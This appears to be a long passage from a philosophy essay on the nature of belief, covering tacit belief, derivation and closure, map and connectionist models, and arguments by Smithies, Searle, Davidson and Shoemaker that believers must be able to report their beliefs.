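The endless series of numbers might not trouble a representationalist much, since a single ability to compare numbers could account for all of it. Schwitzgebel therefore offers a count that does not depend on large numbers. Cynthia can describe the beer in several ways under each of several headings, such as its location, price, brand, number and type of container. The bottles are in the refrigerator door, in the fridge, in the kitchen and in the usual place. There are four of them, about four, and at least three. These descriptions are compatible, so she can believe them all. If there are nine headings with ten descriptions under each, and she can combine them freely, she has 10⁹, or one billion, beliefs about the beer. Storing even one percent of these beliefs about a trivial matter would take ten million representations.

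The nine headings and ten descriptions were chosen for illustration, and some of the combinations would be too long or too odd for Cynthia to have any view about. But the argument doesn't depend on there being a billion beliefs. Six headings with five descriptions each would still give 15,625, and she must have similar sets of beliefs about the ketchup, her roommate and the way to the shops.

William Lycan's essay "Tacit Belief" (1986) begins with a more varied set of examples, which Paterson (2018) quotes in *Doxastic Dispositions*. Lycan's wife Mary has just told him that his tie looks like a prize from a country fair. Lycan thinks it natural to credit her with many other beliefs too, for example that snow in Stockholm does not instantly turn bright orange when it lands, that 10,329 is greater than 10,328, and that she is under eighteen feet tall. Her opinion of the tie is an occurrent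 belief, but she has probably never thought about the snow. Robert Cummins gives a similar example, the belief that crocodiles do not wear silk pajamas.

These beliefs are harder to account for than Cynthia's. "There is beer in the kitchen" is a less precise version of something Cynthia has noticed, but nobody told Mary anything about the colour of snow in Stockholm. Mary would have to infer it from her general knowledge about snow and the assumption that Stockholm is no exception. An account of tacit belief therefore has to allow for more than small changes of wording.

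### Deriving beliefs on demand

The usual representationalist answer is that people store a limited number of explicit, or "core", beliefs and derive the rest when they need them. Dennett described a mechanism of this kind. Suppose Cynthia stores the sentence "there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door", along with the information that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer and that whatever is in the refrigerator door is in the fridge. When a guest asks whether she has any cheap beer in the fridge, the mechanism combines these sentences and she says yes. The same few sentences would let her answer countless other questions. On this proposal, a person tacitly believes that p if she has no stored representation with that content but can swiftly derive it from her explicit beliefs.

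The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who explicitly believes that there are eight planets and only tacitly believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

Schwitzgebel regards this as a substantial retreat. If most of Cynthia's beliefs are tacit, the case representationalists call normal is rare. They would have to say instead that someone who believes that p normally stores something from which they can swiftly derive p. A representationalist could reply that explicit belief is the standard case because it is basic, even if uncommon. Cynthia has her tacit beliefs because she has her explicit ones. This seems a fair defence, provided representationalists can spell out this dependence without counting too many things as beliefs.

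As Hartry Field noted in 1978 and Lycan later, swiftness is a matter of degree. The proposal therefore cannot draw a sharp line between what a person tacitly believes and what she could merely work out, although it can draw one between explicit and tacit belief, because a representation is either stored or not. This vagueness is a minor objection by itself, since baldness is vague too. The serious objection is that speed of derivation gives the wrong answer even in clear cases.

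### What follows too easily

A whole number is divisible by 3 if and only if the sum of its digits is. Someone who knows this rule but has never thought about the number 112 can add 1, 1 and 2, get 4, and conclude that 112 is not divisible by 3. She can swiftly derive this conclusion from what she stores. But as Schwitzgebel says, it seems wrong to say that she believed it before doing the sum, unless she spends a lot of time thinking about which numbers divide which.

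Requiring a faster derivation would not help much. A practised person may add three digits in less time than Cynthia needs to take in the claim that she has fewer than 16,423,300.6 bottles of beer. Counting steps does not help either, because to conclude that there is cheap beer in her fridge, Cynthia has to use what she knows about the brand, its price and the fridge door, which is about as much work as adding the digits.

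A better way to separate the cases is to ask what the person expects before anyone raises the question. If Cynthia opened her fridge and a thousand bottles rolled out, she would be astonished at once, because she already expected it to hold fewer. If a teacher announced that she would divide 112 pupils into three equal groups, most people who know the rule for divisibility by three would notice nothing odd. The fact that 112 isn't divisible by three makes no difference to anyone until they work it out. How quickly someone could derive a claim is therefore a poor guide to whether she already believes it.

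Dropping the word "swiftly" would make the problem much worse, because people would then believe everything that follows logically from their explicit beliefs, as in the idealised models of belief that philosophers call closed under logical consequence. Some of these inferences are harmless. In Drayson's example, someone who can say that Paris is the capital of France and home to the Louvre can generally also say that it is home to the Louvre. For consequences that nobody could state, Drayson cites Giordani's proposal to apply closure only to "implicit" beliefs. This keeps the formal model tidy and avoids implying that people explicitly believe every consequence, but an ordinary person would still implicitly believe theorems that no mathematician has proved.

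Robert Stalnaker's theory of content leads to a similar result without mentioning derivation. He holds that the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Mathematical truths are true in every possible world, so "112 is not divisible by 3" has the same content as "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 therefore also believes that 112 is not divisible by 3, even if she has never heard of the digit rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a parallel example with cosines and says that the result seems absurd. Stalnaker tries to avoid it by treating mathematical beliefs as beliefs about sentences, though few philosophers have followed him. On this proposal, a person can believe that the sentence "1 + 1 = 2" expresses a truth without believing the same of the sentence about 112.

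Contradictions cause a different problem, because in standard logic every claim follows from a contradiction by a short proof. Suppose that a person stores p and also, without noticing, stores not-p. She can take any claim, such as that the moon is full of beer, and assume that it is false. The rule of reductio ad absurdum allows one to reject an assumption that leads to a contradiction, and her stored beliefs already supply one, so she may conclude that the moon is full of beer. Schwitzgebel argues that this derivation is presumably swift enough for its conclusion to count as a tacit belief. If so, anyone with a single hidden inconsistency among her stored beliefs tacitly believes everything.

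Drayson discusses an inconsistency that David Lewis described in his own beliefs. He believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these beliefs rule out the third. Lewis proposed that his beliefs formed overlapping fragments, and that different fragments guided him in different situations. He never used all three beliefs together, so he did not have to believe their conjunction. A representationalist can borrow this idea and say that a person tacitly believes only what she can swiftly derive from beliefs that are active together.

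Fragmentation helps with more than the moon example. Lewis could have swiftly derived from his beliefs about the directions of the street and the railroad that they were not parallel. Without fragments, the account implies that he tacitly believed this while explicitly believing the opposite. It seems more accurate to say that he had not yet put the two directions together. But defenders of the account must now specify which stored beliefs are active in which situations, and a contradiction could still occur within one fragment.

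Another, simpler way to block the conclusion about the moon is to count only the inferences that people tend to make. Someone who discovers that she believes both p and not-p usually gives one of them up rather than inferring whatever she likes. If "derivable" means derivable by the person's own habits of inference, a hidden contradiction no longer commits her to everything. This restriction seems to require only what Dennett's mechanism already suggested, since a mechanism in someone's head need not apply every rule in a logic textbook. It does not help with 112, though, because people who know the digit rule do make that inference when asked.

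### Having a belief and being ready to form one

In 1994, Robert Audi explained cases like Mary's without tacit beliefs. If somebody asks Mary whether she is less than eighteen feet tall, she says yes without having to think. Audi thinks she forms the belief when she hears the question, and that until then she only had a disposition to believe it. In his view, philosophers credit people with far too many beliefs because they make the natural but mistaken assumption that someone who answers quickly already held the belief.

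Paterson agrees with Audi, although he also thinks that believing is a matter of having dispositions. This may look inconsistent, because if believing something is being disposed to say yes to it, then Mary, who is disposed to say yes, already believes it. Paterson answers with the example of glasses that darken in sunlight. Indoors, they do not yet have the disposition to reflect light as dark glasses do, but they are disposed to acquire it when the sun hits them. Similarly, Mary does not yet have the dispositions that would make up the belief about her height, but she is disposed to acquire them.

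The analogy works well for 112, because someone who does the sum acquires new dispositions, for example to object to the teacher's plan for the pupils. It is less convincing for Mary. Before anyone asked about her height, she was already prepared to buy an ordinary bed and would have been amazed to read "eighteen feet" on her medical record. The question gives her a new occurrent thought but hardly changes her other dispositions. Audi could say that her explicit belief about her approximate height explains all this behaviour. That may well be true, but a representationalist who accepts tacit belief would say the same. The two disagree about whether behaviour explained in this way is enough for a further belief.

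Schwitzgebel accepts Audi's distinction between believing and being disposed to believe as real but blurry, and concludes that it is not the distinction between explicit and tacit belief. Representationalists who treated the two as the same could avoid the whole problem by saying that people believe only what they store and are merely disposed to believe the rest. But suppose that Cynthia stores only the sentence about Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. On this view, she would not believe that there is beer in her fridge, even as she got up to fetch one, but she would believe it if she had stored a more general sentence instead. Nobody attributes beliefs in this way. Cynthia believes the first two answers she might give, about beer and about Lucky Lager, however she stores them, but not the answer about 112.

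The difference also affects how we describe reflection. Pettit (1998) begins *Practical Belief and Philosophical Theory* by claiming that philosophy starts by trying to articulate what people believe about matters such as time or freedom, and that these beliefs must exist before they can be articulated. If Audi is right, some of what looks like articulation is the formation of new beliefs. A person who says "of course" to a principle about freedom may have believed it for years or may have just found it obvious for the first time.

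Mark Crimmins proposed in 1992 that a person tacitly believes that p when it is as if she explicitly believed it. This handles the examples better than swift derivability does. Cynthia behaves as if she had a stored belief that there are fewer than 1,000 bottles, but someone who has not done the sum does not behave as if she had one about 112. Similarly, a person with a hidden contradiction among her beliefs does not behave as if she believed everything.

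But "as if" has to apply in some respects and not others. If Cynthia had stored the exact sentence about 1,000 bottles, she might have answered a fraction of a second sooner, and this difference should not disqualify her from believing it. The respects that matter seem to be such things as what she would say, do, infer and find surprising. These are the dispositions by which a dispositionalist defines belief. If they are enough for belief without a stored representation, one may wonder what the representation contributes when it is present. A representationalist who counts the chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early as a belief faces the same difficulty.

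A representationalist can avoid this by adding a causal condition. It must be as if Cynthia explicitly believed that p, and this must be so because of other things she explicitly believes. Cynthia's belief about the 1,000 bottles meets this condition because her stored belief about the four bottles produces the right behaviour. A creature that behaved in all the same ways but had no stored beliefs would not meet it. This combination of Crimmins's idea with the older idea of a stored core seems to be the most defensible account of tacit belief for a representationalist, though it requires that there be a stored core.

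### Whether anyone could find the stored beliefs

Schwitzgebel doubts that representationalists are justified in positing this core. Suppose Cynthia believes that there is beer in the fridge and that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge. She may store only the first belief, only the second, both, or neither, in which case she derives both from something else. According to Schwitzgebel, nothing in cognitive science supports a sharp division between stored and derived beliefs, and it is hard to see how anyone could test which arrangement is correct.

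He considers two tests. Researchers could measure whether Cynthia answers questions about beer faster than questions about Lucky Lager, on the assumption that derivation takes time. But response times also depend on how long the words take to process and on many other things that affect how hard a question is to answer. Researchers could instead look for activity in brain regions associated with explicit inference, but those regions might be active for many reasons while she considers whether there is beer in the fridge. He adds that the distinction has no practical use, since nobody needs to know which of her beliefs Cynthia stores, and that the philosophical literature on tacit belief faded after the early 1990s without making progress. He concludes that representationalists invented a difference to save their theory.

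A representationalist's best answer is probably to distinguish the claim that people store some of their beliefs and derive the rest, and the claim that a researcher can find out whether a person stores any particular belief. A theory can have good support for the first claim without any way to settle particular cases. Cynthia can answer an unlimited number of questions about her beer with a limited memory, so she must work out some of the answers from something she has stored. Representationalists such as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum appeal to other psychological findings to argue that what she stores includes representations with contents like those of beliefs. If these arguments succeed, they also show that there is some line between stored and derived contents.

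This answer is only partly successful. A dispositionalist can agree that Cynthia's brain stores something that explains her answers but deny that it must consist of separate items whose contents match particular sentences about beer. The need for a finite store does not show that the store consists of such items.

Failures to update beliefs may be a better test than response times of whether a belief is stored or derived. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that if beliefs are like sentences, changing one does not automatically change the others, and people sometimes fail to make all the necessary changes. Suppose Cynthia's roommate moves the beer to the cellar and tells her so. If Cynthia had separately stored the belief that she could offer guests a cold drink from the kitchen, she might go on offering one. If she derived it each time from her belief about where the beer was, she should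 stop as soon as that belief changed. Outdated beliefs like this would therefore be some evidence of separate storage, though not conclusive, because she might also have kept her old belief about the location and used it by mistake. No experiment of this kind could sort a billion beliefs, but the example does suggest that whether people store a conclusion or derive it can affect what they do.

Lycan would probably not have worried that ordinary speakers ignore the distinction. In a 1988 passage quoted in Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?*, he suggests that the word "belief" points dimly towards a natural kind, as "water" does, and that only a mature psychology will reveal what it is. He expected it to be some kind of inner state that carries information, perhaps with only a few of the properties that common sense gives to beliefs. On this view, psychologists could discover that the word really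 refers to explicit beliefs, and that most everyday talk of belief is looser. But the theory then no longer fits the ordinary judgments that made Cynthia's countless beliefs seem like a problem.

### Maps instead of sentences

Much of the difficulty comes from supposing that people store their beliefs as separate sentences. Other representationalists compare mental representations to maps. A diagram of the solar system with eight planets represents that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, and nobody has to derive these facts from one another or store them separately. Maps also help explain how beliefs change together. If a cartographer moves a mountain further north, its distance from the coast and its direction to an oasis change too. With a list of sentences, each of these changes would take a further inference.

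Maps also have limitations. It is hard to draw a map that shows some lakes east of the mountain without showing how many, though a sentence can leave the number open. A single map also leaves little room for inconsistent beliefs like Lewis's, which would require several maps and some way of relating them. A map of Cynthia's kitchen that covered everything she believes about her beer would need labels for the brand, the price and her roommate's habits, and some way of showing what she is unsure of.

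The map view also faces a version of the problem about 112. Schwitzgebel points out that if a map contains a triangle, one can derive from it that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees. Someone who knows no geometry does not believe this merely because she has such a map in her head. So a defender of maps must also distinguish what a person believes from what she could work out. But the defender does not have to choose one sentence about the beer as the stored one, since the same map supports a great many sentences equally well.

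### Networks with no separate beliefs

Some models of memory make the idea of separate stored beliefs even harder to apply. A connectionist network consists of many simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Activity passes between units through these connections, and the network learns as its weights change. In the relevant models, storage is distributed, meaning that many weights together encode each piece of information, and superpositional, meaning that the same weights encode many pieces of information at once. One therefore could not delete only the information that cats have fur by removing a part of the network.

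William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that if human memory works like this, the ordinary conception of belief is wrong. Stich restates their argument in two premises. The first is that common sense treats beliefs as functionally discrete states that have contents and help cause other beliefs and actions. The three philosophers called this commitment "propositional modularity". The second is that networks with distributed, superpositional storage have no such states.

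Ramsey, Stich and Garon use the example of Inspector Clouseau. The butler tells Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. He infers that the butler is lying. We ordinarily think that he could have reached this conclusion by thinking of the hotel, the train, or both, and that there is generally a fact about which he did. In their connectionist network, the same weights encode the information about the hotel and the train, and all of them take part in every inference. They claim that there is therefore no way to say which belief led to the conclusion.

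Andy Clark replied that one can identify which belief was the cause without finding a separate state for it, by asking what would have happened if the person had not had the belief. If someone sees a car crash and dials 999, her belief that there has been a crash caused the call, because she would not have dialled without it. She would still have dialled if she had not believed that cats have fur, so that belief did not cause the call. Stich answered with the butler example. Suppose that Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train, but without it he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The train belief would then fail Clark's test even though it was the cause. Such cases are not unusual, because people often have more than one sufficient reason for a conclusion.

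Another reply is that such a network, whose memory is distributed, might have no explicit beliefs but have tacit ones in the same way as Cynthia. Her belief that there are fewer than 1,000 bottles in her fridge is not a discrete stored state, but nobody thinks she lacks it for that reason, so common sense does not require every belief to be discrete.

This reply is right that a belief need not have its own stored representation, but Cynthia's tacit beliefs are a poor model for a mind with no explicit ones. On the usual account, she can derive them from sentences she stores. They also influence what she does through those sentences. If she laughs at a guest who asks whether she has a thousand beers, her stored belief about the four bottles helps explain why. A network without discrete beliefs has no stored sentences from which to derive tacit beliefs, or through which those beliefs could influence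 what it does. The version of Crimmins's proposal that requires explicit beliefs in the background would also exclude the network. Only the unrestricted version would let it have tacit beliefs, because that version requires only that the network behave as if it had explicit ones.

Someone who accepts the unrestricted version has to give up the assumption that there is always a fact about which belief led Clouseau to his conclusion. Schwitzgebel would be glad to give it up. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), the longer paper from which he took his discussion of the fridge, he considers Cynthia, who gets up for a beer. He thinks it is absurd to ask exactly which of her billion beliefs about it moved her, like asking for the one sentence that correctly states the cause of the First World War. The question about Clouseau is a little harder to dismiss, since the hotel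 and the train are different subjects, and a detective can often say which he was thinking of. But Schwitzgebel may be right about most everyday actions, for which people have no such answer.

Stich himself later doubted that the argument could show that there are no beliefs. If common sense is wrong to treat beliefs as discrete, it might follow that there are no beliefs, or only that people have been mistaken about what beliefs are like. Lycan would draw the second conclusion. Stich, with Ramsey and Garon, had objected that the same reasoning would show that phlogiston, the substance that early chemists thought burning things released, exists and is oxygen. He later withdrew this objection because he no longer thought that there was a correct theory of reference to settle such cases. If he is right, a discovery that human memory is distributed would refute the claim that people store their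 beliefs one by one, but it would leave open whether to say that they have beliefs of another kind.

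## Arguments that a believer must be able to report its beliefs

People can usually say what they believe when someone asks. Stich made this access one of his two marks of belief, but he didn't show that a belief must have it. Others have tried to show this, with Declan Smithies and John Searle arguing from consciousness, Donald Davidson from language, and Sydney Shoemaker from self-knowledge. Their conclusions vary considerably in strength, and Smithies comes closest to claiming that anyone who believes that p must be able to say so when asked whether p.

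### Rational norms and conscious judgement

Someone who believes both that a shop closes at five and that it closes at six has made a mistake in her thinking. But a speaker whose language system stores a rule of grammar, and who consciously believes that the rule is false, has not been irrational. Smithies (2019), in a summary of his book *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, builds an argument on this contrast:

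1. Beliefs are subject to norms of rationality, and subdoxastic states are not.
2. Some further difference between the two kinds of state must explain this.
3. Only one difference explains it: the content of a belief is available to conscious judgement.
4. Therefore, a person believes that p only if she is disposed to judge that p when she considers whether p.

Smithies uses "judgement" to mean a conscious experience. Beliefs dispose people to have such experiences but are not experiences themselves, since people keep their beliefs through dreamless sleep. He adds that the judgement must express the state and not merely coincide with it. For instance, a linguist who judges that a rule of grammar is true expresses what she learned from a textbook, not what her language system stores.

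Premise 3 needs the most defence, because inferential integration could explain the difference just as well. Perhaps beliefs have to be consistent with one another, and subdoxastic states don't, because only beliefs combine in inference. Smithies replies with two variations on Stich's example about Chomsky. In both, a person has a mental representation of r and believes that if r, then Chomsky is mistaken.

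In Case 1, the representation is accessible but isolated. The person is disposed to judge that r, but not to infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies thinks her failure to draw this inference is irrational. Since her representation of r commits her to that inference, it must be a belief, even though it is isolated from her other beliefs.

In Case 2, the representation is integrated but inaccessible. The person is disposed to infer that Chomsky is mistaken, but not to judge that r. Smithies thinks this is irrational too. He concludes that the representation is subdoxastic because it does not commit her to the inference.

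Case 1, if it works, shows that a disposition to judge that p is sufficient for believing that p. Only Case 2 bears on whether the disposition is necessary, and the claim that believers must be able to report their beliefs depends on its being necessary.

Case 2 seems to assume what it should prove. Smithies calls the person irrational because, he says, someone who believes a conditional but isn't disposed to judge that its first part is true should normally refrain from inferring the second part. This is good advice for someone who doesn't believe the first part, but whether this person believes the first part, r, is the question at issue. If she does believe r without being able to judge it, she is reasoning by modus ponens from two of her beliefs, and her inference is rational. Smithies's principle counts against her only if people never believe what they are not disposed to judge, which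 is his conclusion.

He could drop the principle and rely on how odd the person seems. If asked, she would say she had no idea whether r was true, yet she would go on believing what follows from it. This is certainly odd, but the fault may lie in her inability to judge that r and not in her inference. Suppose she hears r refuted in a lecture and immediately stops believing that Chomsky is mistaken, along with everything else she had inferred from r. Her representation would then respond to evidence as a belief should. If it did not, we might well criticise her for that. Smithies's description of the case is consistent with this version.

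Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, argues that both cases are under-described. In Case 1, an injury might be interfering with the normal route from r to the person's other beliefs. A state can remain integrated despite interference, so this would not be a case of access without integration. Alternatively, nothing is interfering, and the person's mind is built so that r cannot combine with her other beliefs. Malmgren doubts that the person would then be irrational, because it is implausible that rationality requires something a person could do only by substantially reconfiguring her mind.

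Smithies also gives a real example of access without integration, the Capgras delusion, in which patients believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse. Patients can state this belief but tend not to draw the expected conclusions from it. Malmgren answers that the delusion very plausibly results from an impairment, which makes it a likely case of interference.

Malmgren is tempted by the view that beliefs are open to rational criticism because they are both consciously accessible and directly revisable through deliberation. However, she thinks that some states with neither feature are still significantly integrated with a person's attitudes, and may justify that person's beliefs without needing justification themselves. The representation in Case 2 might be one of these states. If so, Smithies would be right that it is not a belief, but wrong that every unconscious representation either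 both has and needs justification or plays no part in justification.

### "p, and I have no justification to believe that p"

Smithies has another argument, which concerns how beliefs support other beliefs:

1. If an unconscious state could justify a person's beliefs about the world without also justifying beliefs about itself, she could have justification to believe something of the form "p, and I don't have justification to believe that p".
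2. Nobody can ever have justification to believe anything of that form.
3. So any unconscious state that justifies beliefs about the world also justifies its owner in believing that she is in it.
4. It can do so only if its content is accessible to consciousness.
5. Beliefs do justify other beliefs about the world.
6. Therefore, the contents of beliefs are accessible to consciousness.

For example, suppose a stored rule of grammar justified a speaker in believing a certain sentence was ungrammatical, but gave her no justification for any belief about the rule. She might then have justification to believe "This sentence is ungrammatical, and I have no justification to believe that it is". Smithies calls such statements "abominable conjunctions". He also applies the term to a milder version, in which the speaker adds only that it is an open question whether she has justification.

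One objection to premise 2 is that people can have misleading evidence about their own evidence. For example, a woman adds up a restaurant bill correctly, and then a friend she trusts tells her, wrongly, that she has been drugged and her arithmetic is unreliable. Her working supports the total, but the warning supports the claim that she has no justification for believing it. Smithies could reply that the warning removes her justification for the total, so she never has justification for both claims at once. This seems right in this case, since she ought to add up the bill again once she is sure she is sober.

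Premise 1 is harder to defend. G. E. Moore pointed out that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although the statement could easily be true. A person could even have evidence for each half, perhaps from looking out of the window and from a psychologist who has studied her, but she can't sensibly believe both halves together. An abominable conjunction may be absurd for the same reason. If so, a state could give the speaker grounds for the first half, and she could lack grounds for thinking that she had them, without her having justification to believe the whole. Smithies needs to show that justification for each half adds up to justification for the conjunction, and Moore's example gives some reason to doubt that it always does.

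If either argument succeeded, it would come close to showing that a believer must be able to report its beliefs in the ordinary sense, by saying that p when asked. But Smithies requires a conscious judgement, and speech is only the usual way to express one. A creature without language could presumably meet his requirement, since Smithies believes that birds and other animals can gain knowledge of their surroundings from conscious perception.

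Smithies's larger theory adds a stronger claim about self-ascription, which Gertler (2022), in *Smithies on Self-Knowledge of Beliefs*, describes as the thesis that rational thinkers will know all their beliefs. This is easier to accept if a belief is only a disposition to judge, because a person can discover that disposition by considering the question. A contributor to the *Book Symposium* (2021) on Smithies's book objects that his account therefore fails to explain how people know their beliefs in the more standard sense of "belief". For example, if believing that the ice is thin also involves being disposed to keep off it, a person who notices that she judges it to be thin has learned only part of what she needs in order to know that she believes it.

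### Searle's connection principle

Searle argued from consciousness in a different way, in an article of 1990 and in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). A woman who is fast asleep still believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The fatty coating of her nerve fibres is also in her head and is equally unconscious, but nobody calls it a mental state. Searle asked what makes the difference. His answer, the connection principle, is that an unconscious mental state must be one that could in principle become conscious. In outline, he argued as follows:

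1. Every genuine mental state with a content represents things in a particular way. Someone may want water without wanting H₂O, though they are the same stuff.
2. Facts about behaviour and about neurons cannot by themselves make it the case that a state represents something in one way and not another.
3. While a mental state is unconscious, nothing exists of it except facts about neurons.
4. So an unconscious state can represent things in a particular way only because it is able to cause a conscious state that does.
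5. Therefore, every unconscious mental state is one that could become conscious.

Functionalists reject premise 2. A thirsty woman who has never heard of H₂O will go to the tap but may refuse a flask labeled "H₂O". A woman who wanted H₂O under that description would accept it. The two desires have different effects and combine with different beliefs, and a representationalist would add that the two women store different representations. These differences appear to distinguish wanting water from wanting H₂O without any appeal to consciousness.

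Searle answered that such facts are only evidence of how a person thinks about what she wants, and that an investigator who had them all would still have to infer the rest. But the facts could determine the rest even if the investigator has to infer it. The speeds of the molecules in a gas determine its temperature, for example, even though someone given a list of those speeds would have to work the temperature out.

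The word "could" in the conclusion raises another problem. Searle allowed that repression or brain damage might keep a mental state from becoming conscious. Suppose a surgeon could rewire a woman's brain so that she became aware of the mismatch between her retinal images. If that possibility were enough to satisfy the principle, the principle would exclude almost nothing. Searle could insist that the original state must itself become conscious and that surgery would merely create a new conscious state, but he would then need some way to tell the two apart. Stich faced a similar problem with questions that may create the beliefs they seem to reveal.

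Searle used the principle against Chomsky, arguing that rules of grammar which nobody could ever become conscious of are not mental states. The principle would support the intermediate sense of report, which is assent after help. But it requires only that the state could become conscious, and Searle had no doubt that dogs have beliefs even though they cannot assent to anything.

### Davidson on surprise and the concept of belief

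Davidson did doubt it. In "Thought and Talk", Davidson (1975) discusses a dog, borrowed from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, that chases a squirrel through a wood and barks up the wrong tree. It is easy to say that the dog believes the squirrel is in that tree. Davidson sets a weaker intuition against this: when a speaker cannot find the right words, we may wonder whether he has a clear idea at all. He developed his case further in a later essay, "Rational Animals". Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, reconstructs the main argument of the two essays like this:

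1. If a creature has propositional attitudes, it has beliefs.
2. If it has beliefs, it has the concept of belief.
3. If it has the concept of belief, it has a language.
4. Therefore, if a creature has propositional attitudes, it has a language.

Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, supports premise 1 by pointing out that a single thought depends on many others. Nobody can wonder whether a cat went up an oak tree, or hope or fear that it did, without many true beliefs about cats and trees, such as that trees have leaves or needles and that they burn. If we keep listing these beliefs, we soon reach ones that we would have no idea how to look for in a dog. Davidson admits that this suggests only that there can't be much thought without language.

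Davidson also admits that we often explain what animals do by ascribing beliefs to them, and that we have no general alternative. But he thinks an explanation can be useful without being true. An observer who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might have no better way to explain one than to suppose that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. This would be a mistake, since the missile moves as it does because of what its designers believed and wanted. Davidson therefore looks for something that thought requires and only language can supply, and proposes the concept of belief.

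Davidson supports premise 2 with the example of surprise. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised, Davidson says, he must not only lose his old belief but also be aware of a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now, and this awareness is a belief about a belief. He claims that nobody could have the stock of beliefs needed to have any belief at all without being open to such surprises. He does not claim that people think about their beliefs whenever they have one.

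Surprise probably does not require a thought about one's own belief. A woman who finds her pocket empty may think "There was a coin in here this morning, and now there isn't", which is a thought about the coin and the pocket. She can compare what she expected with what she finds without thinking of the expectation as a state of her own that has turned out false. The comparison might make her check the other pocket and look on the floor. This is more than being startled by a loud noise, because what she does next depends on what she expected. Adults often go on to think "I was wrong", but Davidson has to show that every believer could. He observes that anyone with a belief might change her mind, but to do so the woman only needs to replace one belief about the coin with another.

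Davidson would probably reply that replacing one state with another is not enough. A thermostat does that, and he allows that a creature may learn and generalise without grasping the difference between what it believes and what is true. He is right that a thermostat has no beliefs, but it also lacks nearly everything else that believers have, such as the ability to use one piece of information for many purposes, which Evans thought the rat lacked. So we can explain why the thermostat has no beliefs without saying that it lacks the concept of belief.

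The appeal to surprise also makes premise 3 harder to defend. Davidson discusses Donald Weiss's example of Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth, meets no other creatures and has no language. Arthur has learned to heat metal and hammer it out. One day he heats a new metal and it stays hard. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson complains that Weiss's description begs the question, but agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has reflective thoughts and beliefs. Arthur would then have the concept of belief without a language. To save premise 3, Davidson has to say that Arthur cannot be surprised, whatever he does.

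Roskies attributes the problem to the phrase "the concept of belief", which can mean several things. Psychologists often test whether children have the concept by checking whether they can attribute false beliefs to other people, which on the traditional view they learn to do at about four. But younger children say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and we take them to believe it, so on this reading premise 2 would be false. Premise 2 is more plausible if having the concept means only grasping that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies argues that premise 3 is then false, since infants look longer when something they did not expect appears from behind a screen. On a third reading, a creature must be able to attribute beliefs to others, though not necessarily false ones. Roskies accepts that this might require language, but finds no good argument that every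 believer needs this ability. Both premises seem true only if the phrase has an undemanding sense in premise 2 and a demanding one in premise 3, and then the conclusion doesn't follow.

Davidson supports premise 3 mainly with an analogy. A person bolted to the ground could tell in which direction an object lay, but she would need a second position to tell how far away it was. Similarly, Davidson thinks, a creature gets the idea of an objective world by comparing its own responses to an object with those of another creature, and language makes this comparison possible. He concedes that he does not know how to show that this is the only way to get the idea, though he cannot think of another. Roskies objects that two creatures could compare their responses by acting together, without speech. She adds that a creature must already regard its partner as part of an external world before the comparison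 can help.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that a believer must have a language, which is the least demanding sense of being able to report beliefs. Davidson explicitly rejects the view that people cannot think what they cannot say. His position therefore leaves open the possibility that an English speaker believes the rules of her grammar without being able to report any of them.

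### Shoemaker on self-blindness

Shoemaker does not ask whether every believer has the concept of belief, but what follows for a creature that has it. His target is the view that introspection resembles perception, so that people find out about their beliefs by a sort of inner sense. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he argues that if this were right, there could be "self-blind" creatures. A self-blind creature is rational and has the concept of belief, but cannot learn what it believes by introspection, much as a blind person cannot learn the colour of a ball by looking. A second set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare sets out his main argument, which concerns an imaginary self-blind speaker called George:

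1. George has the concept of belief, so he will recognise that there is something paradoxical about saying "p, but I don't believe that p".
2. Since he is rational, he will avoid saying such things.
3. He will also recognise that he should give the same answer to "Do you believe that p?" as to "Is it the case that p?"
4. Plausibly, then, nothing he says or does would reveal that he lacks ordinary knowledge of his own beliefs.
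5. If he could still be self-blind, nobody could be sure that self-blindness was not the normal human condition.
6. It is better to conclude that self-blindness about beliefs is impossible.

The step from 4 to 6 can be challenged, because George might give all the right answers without introspection. *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore’s Paradox* (2003) objects that Shoemaker conflates introspective awareness with self-knowledge. George could know what he believes from the kind of evidence other people have about him. For instance, he might notice himself packing an umbrella and conclude that he believes it will rain. He would then have self-knowledge and still be self-blind.

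Shoemaker can reply that George doesn't need to watch himself pack. When asked whether he believes it will rain, George can consider whether it will rain and answer accordingly, as ordinary people seem to do. If George's method is also ours, it is hard to see what ordinary self-knowledge he is missing. The reply is good, but it supports less than Shoemaker wanted. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, argues that even if self-blindness is impossible, a person's beliefs may still be wholly distinct from her beliefs about them. He thinks features of rational thought can explain why the two go together.

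*A guide to Shoemaker's 'Self-knowledge and inner sense'* also lists Shoemaker's arguments from acting on a belief and from the possibility of deliberation. Roughly, the idea behind them is that one must know that one has a belief to deliberate about whether to keep it. This is plausible when a scientist reviews her commitment to a theory, but less so when Cynthia hears that her roommate has moved the beer and starts looking in the cellar. Cynthia has revised a belief rationally, and to do so she needed to think only about the beer, not about her own beliefs.

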